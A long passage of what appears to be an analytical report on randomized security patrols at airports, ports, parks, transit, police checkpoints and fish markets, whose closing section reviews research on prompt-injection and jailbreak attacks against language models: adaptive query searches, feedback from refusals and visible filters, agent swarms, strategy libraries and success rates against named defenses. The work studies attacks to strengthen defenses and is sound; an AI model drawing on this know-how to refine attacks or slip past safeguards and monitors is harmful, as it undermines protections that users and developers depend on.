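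The Cato writers argue that the service would fail a cost-benefit test even if it covered 20 percent of flights. Their criticism applies to air marshals in general, and IRIS could still improve the choice of flights even if the program costs too much.

The TSA's other system, GUARDS, left even less of a record. USC Viterbi, the engineering school where Tambe's group worked, wrote in 2011 that the TSA was evaluating it. An and colleagues wrote the same in 2012, and neither source reported any results.

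### Patrol boats in Boston

The Coast Guard released more information than the air marshals did. Its two-month trial of PROTECT began on April 4, 2011, according to *From airports to ocean* (2011). *The Port Resiliency for Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism Model*, a Defense Media Network article from the Coast Guard's side, says planners considered every US port and chose Boston partly for its simple geography. PROTECT scheduled 60 days of patrols in advance. Each entry gave a starting time, the areas to visit and their order, and whether the crew should question people, observe or just pass through.

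An and colleagues published charts of how often boats visited each area on each day of the week, before and after the switch to PROTECT. They blurred the numbers for security reasons, so only the shapes of the charts are comparable. Under the old schedules, patrols peaked on the fifth day and dropped sharply on the second. A valuable area might get more visits than a less valuable one on some days and fewer on others. With PROTECT, the drop on the second day disappeared, and the more valuable areas got more visits throughout the week. The Coast Guard had also combined some patrol areas, so the charts don't show exactly the same places.

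Defense Media Network adds that the boats exceeded the required number of visits without more crews or hours on the water. These operational results show that crews could follow the schedule. PROTECT sends boats to valuable areas more often and picks starting times at random, so if the charts had looked very different, the likely explanation would have been that crews were ignoring the schedule. The charts are therefore evidence of compliance, but they don't show how attackers responded.

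People can also misjudge whether a schedule still has a pattern. One Coast Guard user suspected a fault because no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. in 60 days. If each of 60 patrols starts at a random hour, any particular hour has about an 8 percent chance of never coming up, so on average about two of the 24 hours will be missing.

The Coast Guard also used a team of mock attackers, the Adversarial Perspective Team, to assess the patrols before and after PROTECT. The team considered the aims and abilities of people with ties to al-Qaeda and judged how strongly the patrols would deter them. An and colleagues report a "positive trend" in deterrence but give no figures and don't explain how the team reached its judgment.

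The team was not independent of the project either. Its advice had helped persuade the researchers to stop assuming a perfectly rational attacker, and its members presumably knew which patrols were new. They seem to have assessed the port on paper and from observation, without trying to get past the patrol boats.

An and colleagues also use reports of illicit activity as an indicator. There were no documented reports before PROTECT, and crews made more of them afterwards. Businesses in the port commented that the Coast Guard seemed "to be everywhere, all the time". An and colleagues think this supports the model, but the reports may have increased because the mock attackers had also given crews better guidance on how to patrol, or because crews in a closely watched trial wrote more down. The district's commander described the crews as invigorated and more focused, which any new program might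 achieve for a while.

The Coast Guard considered the Boston pilot a success and moved on to New York in February 2012. By that October, it was also testing PROTECT in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Teamcore (2013), the website of Tambe's research group, reported that the pilots in Boston and New York had ended and that work on a wider deployment had begun.

### Measuring attacks that never happen

Taylor and colleagues tried to organize evidence like this. They start from the premise that a security system should reduce the number of attacks, the damage attacks do, and the cost of the defense. Attacks are so rare that evaluators usually have to measure something related, such as how much planning an attack would take or what experts think of the defense. The table shows how Taylor and colleagues rated six kinds of test, and the evidence of each kind about the four systems.

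| Test | Accuracy | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-theoretic analysis | High | Low | Comparisons of computed schedules with simpler ones |
| Experiments with people | Medium | Medium | Laboratory games modeled on the airport |
| Counting foiled attacks | Low | Low | Violations in Los Angeles, illicit activity in Boston |
| Mock attacks on the real defenses | Low | High | None published |
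| Expert evaluation | Low | Medium | Reviews in Los Angeles, the air marshals' evaluation, Boston's mock attackers |
| Measuring deterrence | Low | Low | No published figures |

The accuracy ratings seem to reflect precision and repeatability more than realism. A calculation gets a high rating even though it may rest on false assumptions about the attacker. A mock attack tests the actual guards, including those an outsider can't see, but a single trial is hard to repeat and may not be typical. It can also be dangerous, because armed officers may not know the attack is staged.

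Deterrence is the hardest to measure because it requires knowing how many attacks would have happened without the patrols. If an airport can expect one serious attack every 20 years and a new schedule halves the risk, the chance of going ten years without an attack rises from 61 to 78 percent. That outcome is therefore likely under either schedule. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the risk had fallen below one attack in 40 years, the police would need about 120 years without an attack.

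An experiment that alternates between the old and new schedules would have further problems. Jain and colleagues point out that each schedule would have to run for months while passenger numbers, politics and the attackers themselves stayed the same. Attackers also respond to what they have seen over a long period, so their behavior under a mixture of two schedules doesn't show how they would respond to either one alone. Taylor and colleagues add that switching off a defense to see what happens is impractical at best and may be unethical.

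Even a clear drop in attacks could mean that attackers had moved to other targets. Taylor and colleagues count this as a success for ARMOR, because the airport police are responsible only for their own airport. But the TSA is responsible for the whole aviation system and would gain nothing if attackers went to another airport.

Patrols differ from the detection of credit card fraud and computer intrusion, where attacks are frequent and people can often work out afterwards which ones a detector missed. Defenders there can also try several detectors on the same live data, whereas an airport can follow only one schedule at a time.

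### Adoption, approval and removed patterns as evidence

Jain and colleagues suggest that the most conclusive evidence for ARMOR and IRIS may be that security forces adopted them and kept using them. This argument has some merit, because police and air marshals have information that they can't publish, and they would probably have noticed if the software kept producing foolish schedules. Officers at the airport were free to change ARMOR's rosters but, according to Taylor and colleagues, chose not to. The head of the airport police said that ARMOR made travelers safer, and a group of Israeli transportation security experts judged it a key part of the airport's defenses.

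However, security agencies also adopt methods that have little evidence behind them, so adoption is better evidence that a method fits into people's work than that it stops attackers. In fiscal years 2013 to 2015, the Department of Homeland Security funded the equivalent of 3,131 full-time officers to watch airline passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. GAO later checked the 178 sources that the TSA had cited for its revised list of signs and found that 175 provided no valid evidence for the signs they were cited to support.

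Internal evaluations have a similar weakness. Airport screeners did worse in undercover tests run by an outside contractor than in the same tests run by local TSA staff at the same airports. The air marshals' evaluation of IRIS and the judgment of Boston's mock attackers may both have been sound, but outsiders can't tell without the details.

The best-supported benefit of randomized schedules is that they remove patterns. The old schedules in Los Angeles and Boston had patterns that a patient observer could have found, and the new ones were designed to avoid them. How much this matters depends on whether anyone was watching, and *The Mysteries of Security Games* notes that many attackers do little surveillance.

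Taylor and colleagues conclude that there is strong evidence for preferring ARMOR to schedules made by hand or with equal odds. This seems reasonable for planning patrols that the police would carry out anyway. ARMOR saves schedulers' time, and they describe it as inexpensive to implement, although nobody had measured its full cost or any extra waiting for travelers. A cheap improvement to existing patrols doesn't need proof that it has prevented an attack, but spending $800 million a year on marshals does need some evidence of prevention, which better odds alone can't provide.

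### Use in 2025 and 2026

No public record seems to show that any of the four systems was in use in 2025 or 2026. The latest clear account of IRIS is GAO's, from May 2016. In March 2018, the air marshals changed how they choose flights. HSToday reports that they began covering more high-risk missions of certain kinds, which they typically learn about 72 hours in advance. This probably left fewer marshals for randomly selected flights.

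By October 2012, the U.S. Coast Guard had stated online that its Boston station continues to use PROTECT. The same sentence was still online in 2026, but its age means it is not evidence of current use. An and colleagues listed ARMOR as in use in 2012, when the TSA was still evaluating GUARDS.

In March 2026, the Los Angeles airport police announced random checkpoints in response to events in the Middle East, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *LAX increases security presence amid rising US-Iran tensions*. The police may still use ARMOR to choose the locations, but no public source seems to confirm it.

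## Wildlife patrols and field trials of unpredictable enforcement

Park rangers encounter poaching often enough to predict it from past records, but hijackings are too rare for airport police to do the same. In six years of records from Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, rangers found signs of poaching in 2,602 of 18,254 cases, where each case is one square kilometer over three months. Xu, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, used such records to train software that predicts where rangers will find poaching next.

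Poaching is also closer to attacks on language models because a failed attempt usually sets the attacker back very little. Poachers hide wire snares and leave, so a ranger who finds a snare usually doesn't find the poacher. During one month of patrols in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares but saw three groups of poachers and caught none of them. A poacher who fails normally loses some wire and a few hours' work. He can try again the next day, perhaps knowing a little more about where the rangers go.

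Researchers call models of this setting green security games, and have also applied them to illegal fishing and logging. The best-known system is PAWS.

### From patrol records to routes

The first version of PAWS ignored the terrain. During a three-day test in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, one of its routes crossed a body of water. In Malaysia, another went up ground too steep to climb. The rangers found their own way around both. Fang and colleagues then rebuilt the software for the Malaysian forest, starting with the map.

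The new version divides the forest into one-square-kilometer cells, which are the targets, and describes the terrain in each using 50-meter squares. It then maps routes along ridgelines, streams and old patrol tracks, because animals, poachers and rangers all prefer to walk there. Climbing counts as extra distance. On gentle slopes, each kilometer of ascent adds about eight kilometers, so a six-kilometer walk with 250 meters of climbing uses eight of the ten kilometers allowed per day.

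Next, PAWS estimates what each cell is worth to a poacher. Rangers have sightings from only some cells, so statistical models estimate animal numbers and human activity in the rest. The software gives each cell a range of values, which is narrower where rangers patrol often. It predicts poachers' choices with the subjective-utility formula from the laboratory games. It then looks for the coverage that minimizes the rangers' greatest possible regret, where regret is the gap between their result and the best they could have achieved had they known the true values.

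As with the air marshals' tours, the planned coverage must be achievable with real routes. If every route covers the base camp's cell and one of three others, then covering those three 20, 50 and 50 percent of the time would require covering the camp 120 percent of the time, which is impossible. When PAWS finds a conflict like this, it adds the violated constraint to the problem and solves it again. The forest has about a trillion possible routes, so the software generates good ones as needed instead of listing them all.

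The software produces a list of routes and the probability of choosing each one. On average, 12 routes have a probability above one in a thousand. A team of three to seven people then spends four or five days in the forest, walking one route a day from the camp. A human planner decides on the patrols using the software's list, so the choice of routes may be less random than the computed probabilities imply. The planner can also set how often a patrol goes through unfamiliar ground. Familiar routes are easier to walk, but poachers would soon notice if the rangers never left them. After about three months, the new sightings go into the next calculation.

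### From equilibrium to prediction

Later versions of PAWS rely more on forecasting. Xu and colleagues model each cell as having its own poacher, who sets snares with a probability that the software learns from past records. The software then picks the patrol routes expected to detect the most attacks. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) still describes PAWS as a prediction model combined with a game, but identifies the interaction between the two as something to improve.

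This scoring counts only detected attacks, so it gives a planner no reason to value deterrence. A patrol that scared every poacher out of the park would score zero. In the airport games, the defender benefits if the attacker settles for a less harmful target, whether or not she catches him.

The snares recorded in patrol logs are reliable data for the forecast, but an empty entry may only mean that a ranger walked past quickly. Xu and colleagues therefore train a series of models that each ignore empty entries from patrols below a certain length but keep every recorded snare. The software then combines the models' predictions, using the weights that worked best on records held back from training.

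They tested the forecasts on later years. Given one cell where rangers found poaching and one where they didn't, the model ranked the two correctly about 70 percent of the time in Murchison Falls, 72 percent in Queen Elizabeth and 78 percent in Srepok. Random guessing would score 50 percent. These scores measure how well the model predicts what rangers record, which may differ from where the snares are.

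The planner can also mark down cells where the forecast is uncertain. It values a cell at

*g* − β*gν*

where *g* is the predicted chance of detecting an attack there, *ν* is the uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and β sets how cautious the planner is. With β = 1, a cell with a 30 percent chance and an uncertainty of 0.5 is worth 0.15. A cell with a 20 percent chance and an uncertainty of 0.1 is worth 0.18, so the rangers go there instead.

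Xu and colleagues say that this caution increases snare detection by an average of 30 percent. They calculated this figure by scoring cautious and ordinary plans with the formula above, not by having rangers walk both kinds of route. The cautious plan maximizes that formula, so it could not have scored lower than the ordinary one.

### Tests in Uganda, Malaysia and Cambodia

The field tests mostly checked whether the software could distinguish dangerous areas from safe ones. Gholami, Ford and colleagues report two such tests in Queen Elizabeth National Park in *Evaluation of Predictive Models for Wildlife Poaching Activity through Controlled Field Test*.

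| Test | Extent | Comparison | Finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen Elizabeth, one month | 18 km² | Monthly average for 2003–2015 in and around the same places | 25 signs of illegal activity, against 2.3 |
| Queen Elizabeth, eight months | 243 km² in 27 areas | 5 high-risk and 22 low-risk areas | 15 snare sightings, against 4 |
| Malaysia, several trips of 4–5 days | 130 km walked | 625 km of earlier patrols for a tiger survey | 0.86 signs of people per km, against 0.57 |
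| Murchison Falls, five months | Up to 132 km² | High-, medium- and low-risk cells | Poaching in 43, 22 and 13 percent of cells |
| Srepok, four months | 135 km² at the start | High-, medium- and low-risk cells | Poaching in 33, 11 and 0 percent of cells |

The one-month test shows little, because 19 of the 25 signs were traces of trespassers, such as litter and ashes. The researchers had also deliberately chosen places that rangers seldom visited, so the historical average would have been low however much poaching went on there. The rangers did find a roll of elephant snares and a cache of ten antelope snares before either had caught anything.

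For the eight-month test, Gholami and colleagues did not tell the rangers which areas were high-risk. The rangers recorded about nine times as many snare sightings per kilometer in the high-risk areas as in the low-risk ones. But only two of the five high-risk areas and three of the 22 low-risk areas had any sightings. If the risk labels were assigned at random, at least two of the five areas with sightings would be labeled high-risk about 22 percent of the time.

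The rangers in Murchison Falls didn't know the labels either, but they seem to have guessed them. They walked 5.0 kilometers per high-risk cell, 2.1 per medium-risk cell and 2.5 per low-risk cell. Per 100 kilometers walked, they found poaching in 8.6 high-risk cells, 10.4 medium-risk cells and 5.2 low-risk cells, so the rate was highest in the medium-risk group. This measure is slightly biased against the high-risk group, because a cell counts only once however long the rangers search it. Still, some of the difference in the table probably comes from how hard the rangers looked.

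Srepok gave the most convincing result. In the first two months, the rangers, who travel by motorbike there, covered 2.3 to 2.8 kilometers per cell in each risk group. They found poaching in 14 of 42 high-risk cells, 5 of 40 medium-risk cells and none of 36 low-risk cells. The second two months were similar, and chance alone would rarely produce such differences (*p* = 0.023 and 0.007).

Fang and colleagues call the Malaysian comparison unfair because the earlier patrols were looking for tigers. The Malaysian patrols are also the only ones in the table that used PAWS routes with computed probabilities. Fang and colleagues expected randomization to help "in the long term", a benefit that a few short trips could hardly have shown.

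### Finding more snares and reducing poaching

The forecasts may not explain all of the increase at Srepok, where rangers removed a thousand snares in one month instead of the usual 200 or 300. The sanctuary had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016, and the researchers had sent them to places with little previous patrolling, where snares may have been piling up. The rangers found poaching in 32 cells that month but in only 19 cells in the test areas over two months, so at least 13 of the 32 must have been outside the test areas, where the researchers had not used the forecasts to direct patrols.

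Finding more snares is worthwhile because each one removed may save an animal, but it doesn't show that poaching has declined. Suppose poachers set 100 snares a month and rangers find 20 percent of them. If better routes double the rangers' success rate and poachers respond by setting only 50, the rangers still find 20. Their log shows no change, although the number of snares left in the forest has fallen from 80 to 30. If poachers had kept setting 100, the log would show 40 finds, but 60 snares would remain in the forest, which is worse for the animals.

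Patrols also shape the data that the next forecast will use. Suppose two cells contain the same number of snares, but rangers search the first more thoroughly and find half of its snares, while they find only a tenth of those in the second. The records will show five times as many snares in the first cell. A planner who trusts these records will send still more rangers there and learn even less about the second. Marking down uncertain cells makes this worse, because they tend to be the ones rangers have rarely visited. Xu and colleagues note that planners could also use the uncertainty to send patrols where the data are thin.

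If patrols deter poachers, they create the opposite bias. A well-patrolled cell looks safe, and a planner who moves the rangers elsewhere may bring the poachers back. To account for this, the forecast includes the previous period's patrols as an input. But rangers tend to go where they expect trouble, so past patrols and present poaching can rise together even when patrols work. To measure a real reduction, researchers would need something like regular searches of randomly chosen cells, with equal effort in each, in parks with and without the software.

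None of these tests compared random routes with predictable ones, so they can't show whether poachers would have exploited a fixed route. In 2019, Xu and colleagues were preparing to add PAWS to SMART, software that more than 800 protected areas used to record their patrols. They based their case on the forecasts.

### Ticket inspections in Los Angeles

Three trials elsewhere, on fare dodgers, drunk drivers and fish sellers, come closer to testing unpredictability. According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), TRUSTS, the system used on the Los Angeles Metro, was the only application of security games that had received a true field evaluation, because nobody could run controlled experiments on real terrorists.

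Earlier security games produced fixed schedules, which work poorly for patrols on trains. An officer who stops to deal with an incident may miss the next train and be unable to follow the rest of the day's schedule. *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty* (Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) therefore presents schedules that allow for interruptions.

*Human-Agent Decision-making* describes a fare-evasion experiment that compared schedules computed with game theory with schedules that a random scheduler produced and officers adjusted using what they knew about the situation at the time. Because both kinds of schedule were randomized, the experiment doesn't show how either would compare with a fixed roster.

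Counting the fare dodgers caught would pose the same problem as counting snares, because a schedule that persuaded people to buy tickets would reduce the number caught.

### Sobriety checkpoints in Rajasthan

Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) measured harm directly in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*. They worked with police in the Indian state of Rajasthan to randomly assign 223 police stations to different checkpoint schedules in 2010 and 2011. Before that, police there had almost never tested drivers for alcohol.

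Each station's chief first named the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. In 75 stations, officers set up every checkpoint on the best road and, as far as possible, on the best day of the week. In 72 others, officers moved the checkpoints among the three roads and held them on random days. The remaining 76 had no campaign. Stations in both campaign groups held one, two or three checkpoints a week for up to three months, always between 7 and 10 p.m.

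The table shows how nighttime accidents and deaths changed during the campaign and the 90 days after it, compared with stations without a campaign. The ranges in brackets are approximate 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| | Fixed checkpoints | Rotating checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Night accidents | −8% (−31 to +15) | −35% (−58 to −13) |
| Night deaths | −22% (−55 to +11) | −36% (−75 to +4) |

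The difference between fixed and rotating checkpoints is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. The paper's abstract gives smaller figures for rotating checkpoints, 17 and 25 percent, but the results section reports these as the effects of both kinds of campaign combined.

Drivers seem to have learned where the fixed checkpoints were. Stations with fixed checkpoints caught fewer drunk drivers per night when they held checkpoints more often, but stations that rotated them saw no such decline. Fewer vehicles of all kinds used the checked roads, and the drop was too large for drunk drivers alone to explain, so some sober people were probably avoiding the police too.

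Banerjee and colleagues expected drivers near fixed checkpoints to switch to the second-best road. To test this, they had police hold one last checkpoint on that road after the campaign, and 109 stations did. Officers caught 63 percent fewer drunk drivers in areas with rotating checkpoints than in areas without a campaign. They caught 32 percent fewer in areas with fixed checkpoints, even though police there had never checked that road before. The researchers suggest that drivers who met a checkpoint on one road assumed there would be others. That effect disappeared after about 39 days.

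Better targeting can't explain the advantage of rotation, because two of the three roads were less promising than the one with the fixed checkpoints. The number of checkpoints can't explain it either, because the researchers assigned it in the same way for both groups. But rotation both spread the checkpoints over three roads and made the days unpredictable. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary from a research network that runs such trials, credits the reductions entirely to "surprise" checkpoints. Covering more roads may have contributed as much. A third group with a published rotation, such as the first road every Monday and the second every Thursday, would have helped to separate the two effects.

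The effect is surprisingly large given the low odds of being stopped. With two rotating checkpoints a week, each road had a checkpoint on about one night in ten, and police stopped 13 percent of passing vehicles. If police were no more likely to stop drunk drivers than anyone else, a drunk driver had about a 1.2 percent chance of being stopped on each trip. The usual fine was about $50, which averages 60 cents a trip, although police also impounded the vehicle. Either drivers thought the odds were much higher or they had other reasons to dread a checkpoint. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of learning to the data and estimated that drivers strongly wanted to avoid an encounter with the police.

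They then used the model to find the best way to deploy 20 checkpoints. For drivers who had never seen a campaign, the best plan in the model was to spread the checkpoints over 100 days, with eight on the best road and 12 on the other two. The predicted fall in drunk driving was 67 percent, or 72 percent if the start of the campaign was announced. For drivers who already had accurate beliefs about how such campaigns work, the best plan lasted 20 days and put 90 percent of the checkpoints on the best road, with a predicted fall of 97 percent. These are simulations, but they support the idea behind commitment in patrol games that a defender can gain from letting people know the odds of meeting a patrol, provided those people have something to lose.

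### Fish markets in Chile

In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) compared predictable and unpredictable inspections. Chile bans the sale of hake, an overfished species, every September while the fish reproduce. Sellers work in groups called circuits, which move between street markets on set days of the week. In September 2015, the researchers assigned 83 of 106 circuits to inspections by the national fish service, 39 on a predictable schedule and 44 on an unpredictable one. They also varied whether inspectors came once or twice a week. A seller caught with hake lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings.

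The researchers sent 29 "mystery shoppers" on about 900 visits to stalls, some of them repeat visits, to try to buy hake, so they could measure the illegal trade without relying on what inspectors found. Park rangers have no equivalent measurement.

Compared with circuits that had no inspections, unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points (95 percent interval from about 1 to 38). Predictable inspections reduced it by 6 points (interval from a reduction of 22 to an increase of 10). The difference between the two is statistically significant (*p* = 0.036), but its size is very uncertain because the intervals are wide.

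The researchers kept the number of visits per week the same on both schedules, so extra inspections can't explain the result. But a circuit holds its market in different neighborhoods on different days, so an inspector who varies the day also varies the place. As in Rajasthan, the trial can't fully separate the effect of surprise from that of wider coverage. The unpredictable schedule also cost more, because inspectors had to be on call for longer.

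Even in Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, an agency sometimes does better to concentrate its inspections than to spread them thinly. Suppose a seller in each of two markets can earn $20 a day from hake and risks a $200 fine. Each stops selling if he thinks the chance of an inspection is above 10 percent. If the agency can inspect the two markets with probabilities that add up to 24 percent, it should give each one 12 percent, which deters both sellers. If the total is only 16 percent, an even split gives each market 8 percent and deters neither seller, so the agency would do better to concentrate on one market and give up the other.

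Sellers adapted partly by changing where and when they sold. The same seller was more likely to offer hake in markets and on weekdays that inspectors had not visited. The inspectors had some say in which markets they visited, so this finding doesn't come from random assignment.

Sellers also learned to get through inspections. Some kept the hake in a cooler behind the price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others put fresh fish on ice and said they had frozen it in August, before the ban. Inspectors rarely fined them for this, although the rules forbade selling frozen hake too. By the end of the month, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits used one of these tricks, and after a fourth visit almost all did. Some sellers in nearby uninspected markets had picked up the tricks as well, but the shoppers saw neither trick in markets more than ten kilometers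 from any inspected circuit.

This may be why more frequent inspections didn't help. Weekly visits reduced sales by 16 points and twice-weekly visits by 7, though the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.28). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak argue that sellers learn from each visit both that inspectors do come and what they fail to check. An unpredictable schedule makes it harder to guess when the next visit will be, but in their model sellers learn what inspectors overlook just as fast as they would on a predictable schedule with the same number of visits.

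The fish service also tried to make hake less profitable to sell, using letters, flyers and posters that asked people not to buy it in September. This lowered sales by about 13 points, nearly as much as inspections did on average, though the statistical evidence is again modest, with a standard error of 7 points. Sellers in circuits that had only the campaign didn't start hiding or "freezing" fish. The service has continued the campaign since 2016 and, according to J-PAL's *Information and enforcement to reduce overfishing*, has made unpredictable visits part of its strategy.

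## What attackers on language models can observe and how often they can try

Chilean fish sellers needed several inspections to learn what the inspectors overlooked. Someone attacking a language model can make hundreds of attempts in an afternoon and read the reply to each one. Tests from 2025 and 2026 measure fairly well how much the extra attempts help, but they provide little evidence about deterrence because nearly all of them let the attacker fail without penalty.

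### What a reply reveals

Attackers who download a model with published weights can inspect its inner workings and test prompts on their own computers, where the developer can't count their attempts. Companies that host their models reveal much less. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* that Claude's API has no setting for returning the probabilities the model assigns to its words, and that OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them. Filters often return only a flag or a rough severity level.

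Hiding the target model's probabilities may not help much, because its written replies can be more useful to an attacker. In Nasr and colleagues' main automated attack, a language model writes and revises each injection. They found that the probabilities did not help guide the search and relied on the target's text, which another model also scored from 1 to 10. If the attacker learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, the search would be close to random.

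MELON, one of the defenses tested, runs the agent a second time with a harmless substitute task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. It relies on the attacker not knowing about this check. When the attacker knew nothing about it, the search achieved 76 percent of its goals against an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B, with up to 800 queries per goal. When the attacker had full knowledge of MELON, the search achieved 95 percent, so keeping the design secret gave some protection, but not enough to rely on.

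An attacker learns from a refusal that his attempt failed, and sometimes why. The security company Reco compared two Anthropic models with nearly identical safety scores. Claude Opus 4.8 explained its refusals, pointing out the injected instruction and the warning signs. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty response 61 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for Opus 4.8. An attacker can use an explanation to revise his next attempt, but after an empty response he has to guess what to change.

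Users can also notice some safeguards that don't refuse requests. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Fable 5, classifiers check each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology, and can pass a flagged prompt to the weaker Opus 4.8. The user then sees a message about the switch, so an attacker learns that a classifier flagged his prompt even if he gets an answer. A comment in Hacker News' *System Card* thread quotes Anthropic as writing that its safeguards on requests about building frontier language models, by contrast, "will not be visible to the user". This makes it hard for an attacker to tell a blocked request from a poor answer, but also for an honest user whose request was blocked by mistake.

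In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) came close to testing how much this uncertainty hinders attackers. His system strips instructions out of untrusted text and then carries out the original task with whatever remains, so the attacker sees an ordinary answer whether or not his injection survived. Attackers had ten attempts at each of 30 goals. One attacker saw only these answers and a grader's verdict on whether each attempt had worked, which removed the uncertainty that the design creates. He failed at 87 percent of the goals, as did an attacker who knew the defense in detail. With so few goals, the true failure rates could be anywhere from about 70 to 95 percent.

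Hiding the target's reasoning seems to help the defender. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search for prompt injections, with and without access to the reasoning the target writes before it acts. The attacker in this comparison was Gemini 3.8 Flash, with 150 queries per goal. With its reasoning hidden, another copy of Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 73 percent of attacks, up from 61 percent. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model in the study, resisted 100 percent, up from 92 percent.

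An attacker who plants an instruction in a web page usually can't see the agent's reply or reasoning, so he learns that the attack worked only if the agent does something he can notice, such as sending him an email. Attackers get more feedback in tests. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which contestants could see the agent's reasoning and actions. Kurakin and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, so an attacker who got the agent to use the right tool with the wrong details knew he was close. To get feedback like this, a real attacker would have to set up a copy of the agent and practice on it.

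### Practicing on another model

An attacker who can't copy the target exactly can practice on an older or similar model. But old attacks work much less often on new models. 0DIN, a company that tests models against a catalog of known jailbreaks, found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is incomplete because 0DIN lost access to the model partway through its tests. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1 percent of the prompt injections from public contests run by Gray Swan, a security company, still work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

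Practice can help attackers more when they practice on the same tasks they will later attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes tests with Shade, an attack program that Gray Swan trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models and then ran unchanged against newer ones. With 200 attempts at each scenario, Shade succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 when Anthropic's detectors for injected instructions were off, and in 18 when they were on.

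However, these results apply mostly to an older model, Opus 4.8, because a filter for cybersecurity requests had redirected 95 percent of the requests to it. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, which may be partly because requests that the filter doesn't flag are also weaker attacks.

Kurakin and colleagues measured more directly how much practice helps attackers, by letting them consult a library of strategies that had worked before. The table shows the share of attacks that Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted at 150 queries per goal.

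| Strategy library | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Empty throughout | 91% | 35% |
| Filled by attacking an older Gemini model, then fixed | 73% | 34% |
| Empty at first, updated after successes | 61% | 5% |

Practicing on an older model helped the weaker attacker but made almost no difference to the stronger one. Learning from the target itself helped both, and cut resistance to the stronger attacker from 35 to 5 percent. Each of the 100 goals had its own query limit, so an attacker could have made thousands of queries to the same model before reaching the later goals. A limit on attempts per goal would not account for what an attacker learns from earlier goals.

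### Success by number of attempts

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported overcoming twelve defenses, most of them with success rates above 90 percent. The papers that introduced these defenses had mostly reported rates near zero, often because the defenses had been tested only against a fixed list of known attacks. On 80 agent tasks, a fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defense, while an automated search succeeded on 75 percent of the tasks with up to 800 queries per task.

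The search usually needed far fewer than 800 queries. Successful searches took a median of 13 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 against GPT-5 Mini, and the search typically gained little after the first 100 to 200. Of the defenses added to GPT-5 Mini, MELON raised the median most, to 110 queries. Spotlighting, which marks the text that the model should trust, lowered the success rate most, to 47 percent. Some filters reduced performance on legitimate tasks more than they reduced the attack's success. With one detector in place, GPT-5 Mini completed 42 percent of its legitimate tasks instead of 72 percent, and the search still succeeded on 81 percent of its goals.

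People did better than the automated search. The competition offered $20,000 in prizes and drew more than 500 participants. At least one contestant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that contestants and the search both faced, while the search succeeded on 69 percent of them. Of the people who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75 percent.

However, single submissions rarely worked. In one challenge with GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2 percent succeeded. That rate probably understates a skilled attacker's chance of success per attempt, because many contestants were inexperienced and some may have submitted the same text repeatedly.

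Attacks on newer models tend to need more queries to succeed. In Kurakin and colleagues' main test, eight teams of two AI agents worked on each attack goal, sharing notes, comparing their best attempts and drawing on a total of 320 queries. When Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and target, the target resisted 87 percent of attacks at 150 queries and 66 percent at 320. Three models with published weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each resisted 5 percent or less at 150 queries. The table lists some of these results alongside Anthropic's, including figures for Claude Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat took from the February 2026 system card.

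| Test | Target | Success with fewer attempts | Success with more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks from contests | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% at 1 | 1.0% at 15 |
| Stored attacks from contests | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% at 1 | 4.8% at 15 |
| Shade, coding, detectors on | Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.05% at 1 | 45% at 200 |
| Shade, coding, detectors on | Claude Opus 5 | 0.39% at 1 | 28% at 200 |
| Computer use, safeguards off | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% at 1 | 78.6% at 200 |
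| Agent swarm | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% at 150 | 90% at 320 |
| Agent swarm | Gemini 4 Argon | 13% at 150 | 34% at 320 |

The tests used different goals and attackers, so a row is of little use for comparing one developer's models with another's, but the stored attacks allow that comparison. At 15 attempts, the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3.7 Flash 9.2 percent of the time, the lowest rate for a model from another developer, and against most others between 24 and 53 percent of the time.

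OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are per request, so they don't show how likely an attacker would be to succeed after repeated attempts.

In the swarm test against Gemini 4 Argon, later queries reached goals at a higher rate than earlier ones. The first 150 queries reached 13 of the 100 goals, and the next 170 reached another 21. At a constant rate, about 74 goals would have held to the end instead of 66. With only 100 goals, the difference could be chance, but we would also expect it if the agents learned from each other's notes. The outcome also depends heavily on the attacker. Three weaker Gemini models reached none of the 100 goals within 150 queries, so the share of goals that hold through 150 queries, 87 percent in this test, may fall once stronger attackers are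 available.

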